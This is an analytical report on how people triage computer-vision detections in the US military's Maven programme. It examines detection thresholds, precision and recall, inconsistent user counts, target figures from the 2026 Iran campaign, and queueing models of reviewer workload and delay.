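# Alert triage in large military AI deployments: users, detection volumes and the quality of human review

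## What happens between a machine detection and a human decision?

In alert triage, people sort marks made by a machine. In military use, a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) scans satellite images or drone video and marks anything that looks like a vehicle, a ship or a missile launcher. People then dismiss some marks, study others more closely and pass a few on to the staff who plan strikes. The best documented example is Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017. By March 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region, or in one field such as space) used Maven's main software platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

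### Why the Pentagon started Maven

Maven was meant to address a backlog of drone video that the military could not review. Robert Work, who launched the project as deputy secretary of defense, described the problem at a Georgetown University conference in August 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’: NGA struggles to meet rising demand for Maven AI*. Predator drones were sending back thousands of hours of video. Teams of seven people, working seven days a week, could process about 15 percent of it, and the military threw out the rest. Work wanted machine learning to look at all the video.

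The 15 percent figure is one official's recollection seven years later, and better public figures are hard to find. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen wrote that precise data on the years before Maven is not public. They instead cited a commercial comparison from the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, who told them in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

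Robert Work's founding memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the new team the narrow first task of providing software for "object detection, classification, and alerts" in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, partly to reduce the "human factors burden" of watching it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, said later that year that the team would begin with 38 classes of object. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reported that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and that he did not expect AI to select targets in combat any time soon.

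Cukor's goal and Work's goal are not quite compatible. Tripling the output of Work's teams would have taken them from 15 percent of the video to 45. To cover all of it, the military had to accept that a model alone would screen more than half of the video, and that analysts would see only the parts it marked. The software's selection of footage therefore matters as much as the analysts' review of it.

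The first trials went poorly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later changed their minds in part. During one live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is a strong argument for machine search, though it is only one case.

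### One detection, step by step

A missile truck takes up a very small part of a satellite image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth described the scale of the problem at a meeting transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. He headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for maps and imagery, at the time. He said his analysts look for objects that fill about 0.00002 percent of the field of view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. In an image of 2.5 billion pixels, such an object would cover about 500.

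Next, a computer runs the image through a trained model, which produces a list of detections. Engineers call this step inference. Object detectors typically give each detection a box around the spot, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 for a truck can be read as an 80 percent chance that it is a truck only if the developers have checked the scores against known cases and adjusted them to match.

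A detection describes one place at one moment, and inference takes time, so the detection may be out of date when a reviewer sees it. In 2024 Breaking Defense quoted Whitworth as saying that more models and more detections, running on the computing power of 2017, had begun to slow the process down. A year later, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said the models' time lag had improved by 80 percent since Maven became a formal programme at his agency, but he gave no figure in minutes. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a commercial service outside Maven that marks aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars and delivers the results within hours of taking the picture. A parked railcar will probably still be there after a delay of hours, but a missile truck may have moved.

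Engineers then set a threshold, and the software does not show anyone detections that score below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the truck scored 0.45, no analyst will see a mark on the truck, even though it is in the image and in the model's output. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public description of its work, gives no thresholds for Maven.

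Software also has to merge repeated detections of the same object. A detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one object, and standard software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. In video, a truck that stays in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second can produce 300 detections unless a tracking program links them into one. Matching detections from different days is harder, because the software has to work out whether a truck photographed on Monday and a truck photographed on Tuesday are the same one.

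The remaining detections appear on users' screens. In Maven's main platform, a detected truck appears inside a yellow box on the satellite image or drone feed, and users can also work from a shared map on which they switch types of data on and off. The detection is now an alert, because a person has to act on it. In triage, that person accepts the label, rejects it, or sets it aside for a closer look. CSIS states that human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels and that the platform makes this quick and straightforward, but it does not say how much checking an acceptance involves. An officer quoted in Manson's book and by Kraus used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm many times in quick succession.

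CSIS also claims that the platform speeds up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence is that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. This comparison covers pace and staffing but doesn't measure the rigour of each judgement.

An accepted alert can lead to a nomination, a proposal to treat the object as a target. In a clear example from 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine. Kraus reports that the corps sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", packages that often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans chose the name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia, but it also fit the corps's role, which was to make proposals and leave the decision to fire to someone else.

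Before an attack, somebody must also make a positive identification. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that this means telling a decision-maker how confident the analyst is that the object is what it seems to be, and above all that it is not a noncombatant. A model produces a label such as "Truck, 0.8" from shape and pixels. The person making a positive identification must judge whose truck it is and whether the law of armed conflict and the commander's rules allow an attack on it. The target engagement authority, the person with delegated power to order the strike, takes the final step. Whitworth said that ensuring positive identification is the prerogative of the president, the secretary of defense and the authorities to whom they delegate, and he has repeatedly said that Maven aids decisions but does not make them.

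Officials tend to run these steps together in public. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform in March 2026. In his remarks as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a few mouse clicks turn something on the screen into a "detection", the detection moves into a workflow, and the user chooses a course of action and then proceeds to "action" the target. This use of "detection" refers to something the user creates by clicking, while engineers use the word for something the model has already produced. A former senior defense official complained to DefenseScoop that people who watched the video of the demonstration concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East, which the official denied.

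The loose vocabulary matters most when people compare numbers. Three hundred detections of the imaginary truck merge into one alert. The alert may lead to a nomination, and the truck becomes a target that someone may strike only if the nomination is approved. Published figures come from different points in this process, so dividing one by another doesn't produce a meaningful rate. Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed on 267 points of interest on its busiest day, and CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

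### NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System

The name Maven refers to two systems. NGA Maven produces computer-vision detections, and the Maven Smart System (MSS) is Palantir's platform, where users see those detections alongside other data and plan what to do. Rear Admiral Liam Hulin told a conference covered by Breaking Defense that MSS drew on 179 live data feeds in 2024 at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East.

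Maven's detections and the MSS platform can each be used without the other. In Maven's early years, users saw its detections in the programs they already had for watching drone video, and Cukor began work on a dedicated platform only in 2018. NGA Maven still feeds many other programs; Whitworth counted more than 35 in May 2025. A person can also use MSS all day without reviewing a detection. In September, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The number of MSS users therefore doesn't show how many people do triage.

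Even the officials in charge have not always distinguished MSS from the computer vision models. When an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Whitworth whether Maven was the AI that his agency applied to computer vision, he replied that it was a graphical user interface and a decision process, which describes MSS better than it describes his agency's models. He distinguished the two correctly a few minutes later.

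Responsibility for the two has also changed. In 2022 the Pentagon split the programme. NGA took the imagery work, including the models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which Stanley now heads, paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered another change. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo, which transfers administration and oversight of MSS from NGA to a program office in the CDAO and makes MSS a program of record, meaning an approved programme with its own budget line. NGA Maven already had that status, so the Pentagon now has two programs of record with Maven in the name, or will have once the change is complete. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September 2026.

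On paper, the CDAO runs MSS and NGA runs NGA Maven, though the evidence for NGA's role is weaker. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the memo, nothing would in theory change for NGA's Maven, but that she meant to check. NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer. The division matters for triage because when a reviewer rejects a bad detection in MSS, the people who could use that rejection to improve the model work for a different organisation.

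### Counting right and wrong marks

Each piece of an image has four possible outcomes, because an object is there or not and the model marks it or not. In an example with invented numbers, engineers divide an image of a desert into 1,000 square tiles, 20 of the tiles contain one missile truck each, and the model marks 50 tiles.

| | Truck present (20 tiles) | No truck (980 tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Model marks the tile | 16 correct detections | 34 false alarms |
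| Model does not mark it | 4 misses | 946 correct silences |

Three measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of marks that are correct: 16 of 50, or 32 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that the model marks anyway: 34 of 980, or about 3.5 percent.

The false alarm rate on empty tiles is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are wrong. A developer could truthfully say that this model raises a false alarm on fewer than 4 percent of empty tiles, while the analyst who reviews its alerts finds that two in three are wrong. Only 2 percent of tiles hold a truck (the base rate), so even this small error rate produces more false alarms than there are trucks.

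Raising the threshold changes precision, the false-alarm rate and recall. If the model now marks only 16 tiles and 12 of them hold trucks, precision rises to 75 percent and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.4 percent. Recall falls to 60 percent, so eight trucks go unmarked instead of four. Whoever sets the threshold has in effect made part of the triage decision before human review begins.

Triage takes place between the display of an alert and the nomination of a target, and it has its own table. At the original threshold, the reviewer receives 50 alerts, of which 16 are real. If the reviewer accepts 14 of the real alerts and 5 of the false ones, precision rises from 32 percent to 74 percent, which is the improvement the military employs reviewers to make. Recall over the whole chain falls from 80 percent to 70 percent because the reviewer dismisses two trucks that the model found. A reviewer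 who looks only at alerts never sees the four trucks that the model missed, and so can lower the model's recall but cannot raise it.

The five false alarms that the reviewer accepted still have to pass positive identification and approval, where somebody else may catch them, though checking them takes that person's time. But in the process officials describe, nobody rechecks the two trucks that the reviewer dismissed. NGA keeps its old images, and Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that his analysts make most of their discoveries when they return to the archive after a later hint, but by then a missile truck has usually driven away.

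## How many people use these systems, and what do the user figures count?

The desert example had one reviewer, but real headquarters give thousands of people access to the software. The fullest public description of these users comes from CENTCOM.

### Accounts and regular users at CENTCOM

In August 2024 Rear Admiral Hulin, then CENTCOM's deputy director of operations, said that the command had about 13,000 MSS accounts. According to Breaking Defense, he counted about 2,500 of the account holders (19 percent) as regular users, meaning that they logged in "at least a few times a week". The other 10,500 or so logged in less often, and some may never have logged in.

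These people worked in CENTCOM's headquarters and more than 20 subordinate ones. An even spread would give each roughly 600 accounts and 120 regular users, though the real spread is probably uneven.

People can have good reason to hold an account they use only occasionally, so a share of 19 percent doesn't mean that the software failed to catch on. Staff officers used to read data off one system and retype it into another, a routine sarcastically called "swivel chair integration". With MSS, one person enters the data once, or the software takes it straight from a sensor, and everyone else can look it up. A logistics officer might check the shared map every other week and never dismiss an alert. The 2,500 regular users probably include many people like this too, since someone whose job was sorting detections would log in every shift.

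Hulin's figures are also two years old. CENTCOM has since fought an air war against Iran, and industry sources told CSIS that the number of data sources feeding the command's platform has increased significantly from 179 in 2024.

### Counts for the whole military

The Pentagon's first large MSS contract, in May 2024, was supposed to extend the platform to "thousands of users" at five combatant commands, including CENTCOM, as Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. This increase is a poor guide to the number of users, because a ceiling is only the most the government may spend. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) said officials had not yet decided to buy anything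 with the extra money.

User counts come mostly from speeches. In May 2025 Whitworth said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users across three security domains (separate networks for different levels of secrecy). The newest totals are from James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Terrill of Military Times reports that the Marine Corps published its own count before a training meeting in August 2026.

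| Date | Speaker | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Hulin, CENTCOM | About 13,000 | MSS accounts at one command |
| August 2024 | Hulin, CENTCOM | About 2,500 | People at that command who log in at least a few times a week |
| May 2025 | Whitworth, NGA | 20,000 | "Active users" of NGA Maven, through more than 35 tools |
| January 2026 | Mazol, Pentagon (speaking in September) | About 50,000 | People "using Maven", in a talk about MSS |
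| Summer 2026 | Marine Corps | About 5,500 | Marines who used MSS in one month |
| September 2026 | Mazol, Pentagon | Over 100,000 | People "using Maven", in a talk about MSS |

The safest comparison in the table is between Mazol's two figures, which imply that the number of users doubled in about eight months. He gave both figures together, so he was presumably counting the same thing each time. Every other pair of rows differs in who counts as a user, which system they use, or how much of the military the figure covers.

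### Joining the counts

CENTCOM has about five times as many account holders as regular users, so its user count depends on which group is meant. Neither Whitworth nor Mazol defined "user". Mazol's 100,000 could all be regular users, but he may have been counting accounts, since he said that people "want to sign up as quickly as they can". In that case, about 19,000 of them would be regular users if CENTCOM's 19 percent held everywhere. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, since Hulin described his command as a heavy user.

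The difference between NGA Maven and MSS also complicates the user counts, because each has users who may never use the other. Some soldiers are hard to place in either group. Whitworth described an NGA system called GAMBLER that sends detections to handheld devices carried by people from the brigade commander down to members of a platoon, but he did not say whether his figure of 20,000 included them.

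The published figures conflict if they all count the same thing. Whitworth said that NGA Maven's user base had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and more than doubled since January 2025, so it had fewer than 5,000 users in March 2024 and fewer than 10,000 in January 2025. Yet CENTCOM alone had 13,000 MSS accounts between those dates, and a news story carried by LexisNexis reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told a House committee in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. These figures could all be correct if Sankar was counting MSS accounts across the whole military and Whitworth was counting people who actively used his agency's product.

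Reports on Maven have nevertheless merged the two counts. In May 2025 DefenseScoop cited Whitworth's figure of 20,000 "active Maven users" in an article about the MSS contract, without noting that he meant NGA Maven. CSIS later wrote that MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users that month. It combined this with Palantir's claim that the platform's user base had doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS gave the current number in 2026 as roughly 80,000, which equals two doublings of 20,000 in a year.

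If the 80,000 is roughly right, it is probably right for active users and too low for accounts. It falls between Mazol's 50,000 and his 100,000, and the same calculation gives about 50,000 for January 2026, which matches his figure. But for August 2024 it gives only about 7,000 MSS users in the entire military, barely half the number of accounts at CENTCOM. CSIS doesn't say whether it means active users or accounts, so a reader who wanted to calculate alerts per person wouldn't know which one the 80,000 counts.

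Old counts are also still repeated. In a report on the Pentagon's 2026 decision to make Maven a core military system, Tom's Hardware wrote that Maven "now" had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. That was Whitworth's count from the year before. According to Mazol, the platform already had 50,000 users in January.

### The Marine Corps and NATO

The Marine Corps count is the clearest in the table because it covers one service, one platform and one month, but it includes anyone who used MSS for any purpose. Terrill reports that the Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so a Marine who used MSS only to file a routine report would presumably count among the 5,500.

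That number will probably rise. The Corps's earlier licence, from August 2025, covered particular units and worked only on the military's secret-level network. A new licence took effect on 1 October 2026. Under the official message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), everyone in the listed commands is eligible, at any level, on each network they may already use. The message also adds the command in charge of the Marine reserves.

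According to the message, several senior Marine headquarters get their accounts through the combatant command they serve, not through the Corps. Adding counts by service to counts by command could therefore count a Marine on such a staff twice. A person with accounts on the unclassified, secret and top secret networks could also be counted three times in a total of accounts rather than people.

Public information about NATO covers which headquarters have the system, not how many people use it. The alliance bought its own version of MSS in March 2025. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a year later it was running at NATO's supreme military headquarters in Belgium and a joint command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, and that a third headquarters, in Norfolk, was about to receive it. Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk,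 said NATO was putting the platform into all its operational headquarters, and that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

In June 2026 NATO announced that the system had reached full technical and operational readiness. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters, adds that Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. Full readiness means that the software works and the headquarters can use it, whether it has a few hundred users or many thousands.

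### Use during the war with Iran

Mazol linked the jump from 50,000 to 100,000 users with Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day air campaign against Iran. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson described the same surge as a month-over-month rise in MSS use of 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones. The article doesn't say whether these percentages refer to logins, hours or people, so the same number of staff working longer shifts could also produce a rise.

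The spokesperson also said that peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads or writes. Breaking Defense mistakenly calls tokens mathematical operations, but a model performs a vast number of operations for every token. If 20 billion was the new peak, the old one was about 440 million. That 45-fold increase is far more than a doubling of users could explain.

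One question to a chatbot and its answer can take several hundred tokens, and a heavy user who writes code with AI can use 250,000 in a day. Twenty billion tokens is as many as 80,000 such users would use in a day. Mazol's figures suggest that MSS had between 50,000 and 100,000 users at the time, so the average user would have had to use about as many tokens as a full-time programmer working with AI. It is more likely that automated software used many of the tokens. MSS lets users build agents, programs that carry out routine tasks on their own, and Terrill reports that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. If a language model read all of those pages, at roughly 600 tokens each, it would use 3.6 billion tokens.

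None of these figures measure the work of sorting detections. The object detectors that mark trucks in satellite images do not read or write text, so the number of detections and the number of tokens could change independently. But according to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA, has said that language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Some of the 20 billion tokens may therefore have gone into summarising detections for people who never looked at the images.

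### How many users sort detections?

The Pentagon has not published how many people review detections, and that number cannot be worked out from the user totals. According to CSIS, computer-vision detections are only one of the six basic capabilities of MSS listed in Palantir's documentation.

Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that NGA has about 16,000 people, of whom about 1,500 work with the combatant commands, the services and joint task forces. A combatant command has 80 to 100 of them on average, and the more active ones may have 120 or 130. He didn't give a figure for CENTCOM. If its team had 130 members in 2024, there was one NGA specialist for every 19 regular MSS users there, and one for every 100 accounts.

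Those specialists do much more than review Maven's output. Whitworth said that NGA invests most of its time and energy in warning, or watching for changes in what other countries' forces are doing, and the agency also makes maps and charts. Training the models creates extra work, because people have to label images. At the August 2024 conference that Breaking Defense covered, Whitworth said his workforce would "have a problem" if he took 15 percent of their day for labelling, and that he had no more people than before.

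So a team of 130 could contain far fewer than 130 people who sort detections. The command as a whole could have more than 130, because its own intelligence staff and those of its subordinate headquarters can also review detections. The 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. Any estimate of workload depends heavily on which number is used. If a command had to handle 10,000 alerts a day, an invented figure, there would be 4 alerts for each of 2,500 regular users, about 77 for each member of an NGA team of 130, and 500 for each person in a cell of 20.

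## How many detections are produced, and how many can people review?

No command has published how many alerts its staff receive in a day. Officials have given round numbers only for the detections that models produce and the targets that US forces strike. The amount of review work between those two stages depends on a few quantities that can at least be identified by arithmetic.

### Detections and pages of text

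In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was using AI to help sift through "the millions of detects we get a day". This is the only official figure for Maven's detections with a unit of time. In a speech that NGA published a year earlier, he had mentioned only "large volumes". Most recently, in March 2026, the agency's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a House subcommittee that NGA Maven "produces millions of detections" (*Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*, 2026). He didn't say over what period, so outsiders can't tell whether the volume had grown in the ten months since Whitworth's speech. It probably had, because Markham also reported over 30,000 active users, up from Whitworth's 20,000.

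Round numbers from officials are poor evidence of growth. Markham said that NGA's web service for commercial imagery delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2025. Whitworth had given the same number for 2024, so either deliveries barely changed or somebody reused the old figure.

A bigger problem is that Whitworth did not say whether he counted detections before or after software merged repeated detections of the same object. If he counted before, and every truck produced 300 detections like the one in the drone video, a million detections would come from about 3,300 trucks. If he counted after, there would be a million separate things to look at. He may also have meant a mixture, since a satellite image usually yields one detection per object and a video yields many.

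MSS also takes in text, and the 6 million pages a day that Terrill reported come to about 70 a second. At one minute a page, reading one day's pages would take 100,000 hours, or 12,500 eight-hour shifts. Markham put NGA's entire workforce at just over 15,000. People can therefore read only what software selects or summarises for them. If the software leaves out a page that matters, nobody looks at it, just as nobody looks at a detection that falls below the threshold.

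### Targets

Figures for the other end of the process are more precise, though they count different things.

| Period | What the figure counts | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, some days | Points of interest passed to Ukraine | 70 | 70 |
| 2022, busiest day | Points of interest passed to Ukraine | 267 | 267 |
| 2026, first 24 hours in Iran | Targets struck | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
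| 2026, first 96 hours in Iran | Targets struck | Over 2,000 | Over 500 |
| 2026, after three weeks in Iran | Targets struck | Not given | 300 to 500 |
| 2026, all 38 days in Iran | Targets struck | 13,000 | About 342 |

The Ukrainian figures come from Kraus. For Iran, Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, gives the first day's count and a CSIS estimate of the later pace, Terrill gives the count for the first 96 hours, and Harper quotes Stanley on the whole campaign. The Iranian figures are reasonably consistent. If US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four days, they averaged about 333 a day from the second day to the fourth, which is close to the average for the campaign.

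The first day is a poor measure of how fast people can review new detections, because air forces usually choose a campaign's opening targets well in advance and staff may have had weeks or months to study many of them. Reviewers probably felt more time pressure in the following weeks, when planners had used up their prepared lists and had to find moving targets.

Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a summary of a WIRED excerpt from Manson's book, gives a much higher figure. It attributes to NGA officials the claim that US forces went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with the help of computer vision, and then to 5,000 once Maven included language models. Taken literally, this can't describe the war with Iran, because 5,000 strikes a day for 38 days would total 190,000, almost 15 times the number Stanley gave. If the summary is accurate, the officials more likely meant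 the number of targets that staff could process in a day.

The millions of detections and the 342 strikes don't show what share of detections people reject, because the military has not disclosed the volume at any stage in between. The figures also cover different work: Whitworth's covers what NGA did for every command in 2025, while Stanley's covers one campaign in 2026. Some of the targets in Iran may also have come from sources other than computer vision.

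### How long would review take?

Suppose, for illustration, that people had to review one million detections a day and spent 10 seconds on each. They would need about 2,780 hours a day, or 347 eight-hour shifts with no breaks and no time between detections.

One million is a low reading of "millions", and 10 seconds per detection is a guess. The number of shifts needed is proportional to both, so five million detections at 10 seconds each would need about 1,740 shifts, as would one million at 50 seconds each. But if the million detections came from 3,300 trucks and software perfectly merged the detections of each truck, one person could review all the trucks in just over nine hours. The quality of the merging therefore affects the workload far more than whether a review takes 8 seconds or 12.

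The load on each person also depends on who shares it. If Markham's 30,000 active users split one million detections evenly, each would have about 33 to review, which would take less than six minutes. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that roughly 1,500 NGA staff work with the commands, services and task forces. If they split the detections instead, each would have about 667, or nearly two hours' work. Neither split is realistic, because many of these people have other work, and an analyst in Hawaii can't easily take over a backlog of drone video in Florida if it is on a network the analyst can't access.

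"We can't hire ourselves out of this problem", Whitworth said in the speech that NGA published in 2024. In an interview on Audioboom, he said that the volume of data from space had grown substantially over 15 years while the number of people assigned to interpret it had not.

Computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Markham testified that automated tools now do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. The two figures are consistent, because if people do only 70 percent of the work on each image, the same people can cover about 43 percent more images. However, the figures may not describe the same tools or the same year, and neither measures how many alerts people reviewed.

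### A thousand decisions an hour

The Army has a more demanding aim. Whitworth said its leaders wanted units to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. Since dismissals count as decisions, the aim does not mean 1,000 strikes.

One person making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people splitting the same 1,000 decisions would have 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to reject a shadow that a model has marked as a truck, but it seems short for working out whom a real truck belongs to and whether there are civilians nearby.

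Whitworth did not say how large a unit the Army had in mind. The 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell has 20 people, but some members of such a cell probably plan routes, match weapons to targets or keep the systems running. If five of the 20 made the decisions, each would have 18 seconds per decision.

The calculation also assumes that one person can finish a decision alone. Suppose that the 20 reviewers dismiss 900 alerts and pass the other 100 to one officer, who must approve or reject each one. The officer then has 36 seconds per target, half the time that each reviewer had, for a decision with much graver consequences. Adding reviewers would not give the officer more time, and they might pass on more targets, which would leave less time for each.

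Whitworth called the aim a "vision" and reported no unit that had achieved it. On a smaller scale, he reported that one targeting cell's time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes during an exercise, a result that Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) also covered. But a cell that can process one target in minutes can still fall behind when a thousand come in at once.

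### Why alerts wait

Dividing the hour into equal slices of 72 seconds assumes that a new alert appears at the exact moment when a reviewer becomes free. In practice alerts come in clumps. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, uses a few quantities to work out the resulting delays:

- The arrival rate is the number of alerts that reach the team in an hour.
- The service rate is the number that one reviewer can finish in an hour. At 72 seconds each, it is 50.
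- Capacity is the service rate multiplied by the number of reviewers. Twenty reviewers can finish 1,000 an hour.
- Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity. If 900 alerts arrive in an hour, it is 0.9, or 90 percent.

For one reviewer, a standard formula gives the average time an alert waits before review begins:

average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

The waiting-time calculation assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 72 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply.

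Delays rise steeply at high utilisation because a reviewer can't use idle time from a quiet period to review alerts that arrive later. Suppose ten extra alerts reach a reviewer who can finish 50 an hour. At 50 percent utilisation, 25 alerts normally arrive each hour, so the reviewer clears the extra ten in 24 minutes. At 95 percent, 47.5 arrive each hour, which leaves time for only 2.5 extra alerts an hour. Clearing the ten then takes four hours, and another batch has probably arrived by that time.

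| Utilisation | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with 20 reviewers sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 80% | 4.8 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 90% | 10.8 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 95% | 22.8 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 99% | About 2 hours | 5.7 minutes |

Alerts wait much less time for the team than for the lone reviewer at the same utilisation, because when all 20 reviewers are busy, one finishes every 3.6 seconds on average and can take the next alert in the queue. This works only if any reviewer can take any alert. If one person handles ships, another handles radar images and a third is the only one with access to a particular network, the team is closer to several separate queues, and its waits move towards those in the middle column.

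The Army's aim would put a cell of 20 people who take 72 seconds per alert at 100 percent utilisation. If 1,000 alerts really arrived every hour, the queue would keep growing over time and the average wait would never settle, even though the cell could in theory review 1,000 alerts an hour. Two more reviewers would bring utilisation down to 91 percent and the average wait to about 20 seconds. In this case a little spare capacity makes a large difference, but it looks like waste to anyone who checks the staffing against the daily average.

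### Why bursts matter more than averages

The table assumes that detections arrive at the same average rate all day, but in a war the rate varies. A satellite pass can deliver images of a whole province at once, and an enemy missile launch can set every analyst searching for launchers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same cell keeps 20 reviewers on duty around the clock and receives 12,000 alerts in a day. That is an average of 500 an hour, which puts utilisation at 50 percent. If alerts arrived at that rate all day, almost none would wait for review.

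Suppose that half of them arrive within two hours. During the burst, 3,000 alerts arrive each hour and the cell finishes 1,000, which leaves a backlog of 4,000. If the cell reviews alerts in order of arrival, it reaches the last one from the burst four hours after it arrived. The other 6,000 alerts arrive over the remaining 22 hours, at about 273 an hour, so the cell needs five and a half hours after the burst to clear the backlog. Over the whole day, the cell's utilisation is still 50 percent, but the average wait is 75 minutes and 47 percent of alerts wait more than an hour.

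A four-hour wait may not matter for an alert about a building, but it can make an alert about a missile truck worthless because the truck may have moved. Reviewing that alert then takes time away from a truck that is still there. The cell would need 60 reviewers to keep up with this burst, and most of them would have little to do for the rest of the day.

If the cell can't triple its staff, its 20 reviewers could cut the time they spend on each alert from 72 seconds to 24, but they might make more mistakes. They could also review the newest alerts first, which would let them keep up with moving targets but leave the oldest alerts to expire unseen. Or someone could reduce the number of alerts, for example by raising the threshold. A reader told only that the cell handled 12,000 alerts that day could not tell which of these had happened.

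Published target figures suggest that bursts of roughly this size are realistic. The 18th Airborne Corps's busiest day in 2022 had almost four times as many points of interest as the days when it sent 70. The first day of strikes on Iran had about three times the campaign's daily average. These are counts of finished work, though, and the alerts behind them may have come in sharper or gentler bursts.

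NGA may also have less spare capacity for emergencies than it once did, if its staff already work at what used to be an emergency pace. In May 2026 its new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said the pace of work in several regions was no longer a surge: "It is our baseline. It is our new normal." Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) reported her remarks, which included no figures for staffing or alerts.

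### Computing limits

Images queue for computer processing before people can review any detections. The slowdown that Whitworth described in August 2024, as quoted by Breaking Defense, happens in any queue as utilisation approaches 100 percent.

By the following spring, Whitworth had reported the 80 percent cut in latency, the time lag in running the models. He told The Cipher Brief that the speed of inference was the best measure of what kind of year his agency was having. In his 2026 testimony, Markham said combatant commands had reported that NGA Maven cut the time to detect an object of interest "by as much as 80 percent in some cases". The two figures should not be read as measuring the same thing, because Whitworth's describes computer processing and Markham's describes the best cases of a task that may include human work.

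An 80 percent cut in latency can come from much less than a fivefold increase in capacity, because a small increase can greatly reduce delay in a queue close to its limit. Suppose that a set of processors can analyse 100 images a minute and 95 arrive. In the simple model used above for one reviewer, waiting and analysis take an average of 12 seconds per image. If engineers raise capacity by 20 percent, to 120 images a minute, the time falls by 80 percent, to 2.4 seconds. If arrivals then rise to 115 a minute, it returns to 12 seconds. The percentage alone doesn't establish how much capacity NGA gained, and it may well have done better than this, for instance by making the models much faster.

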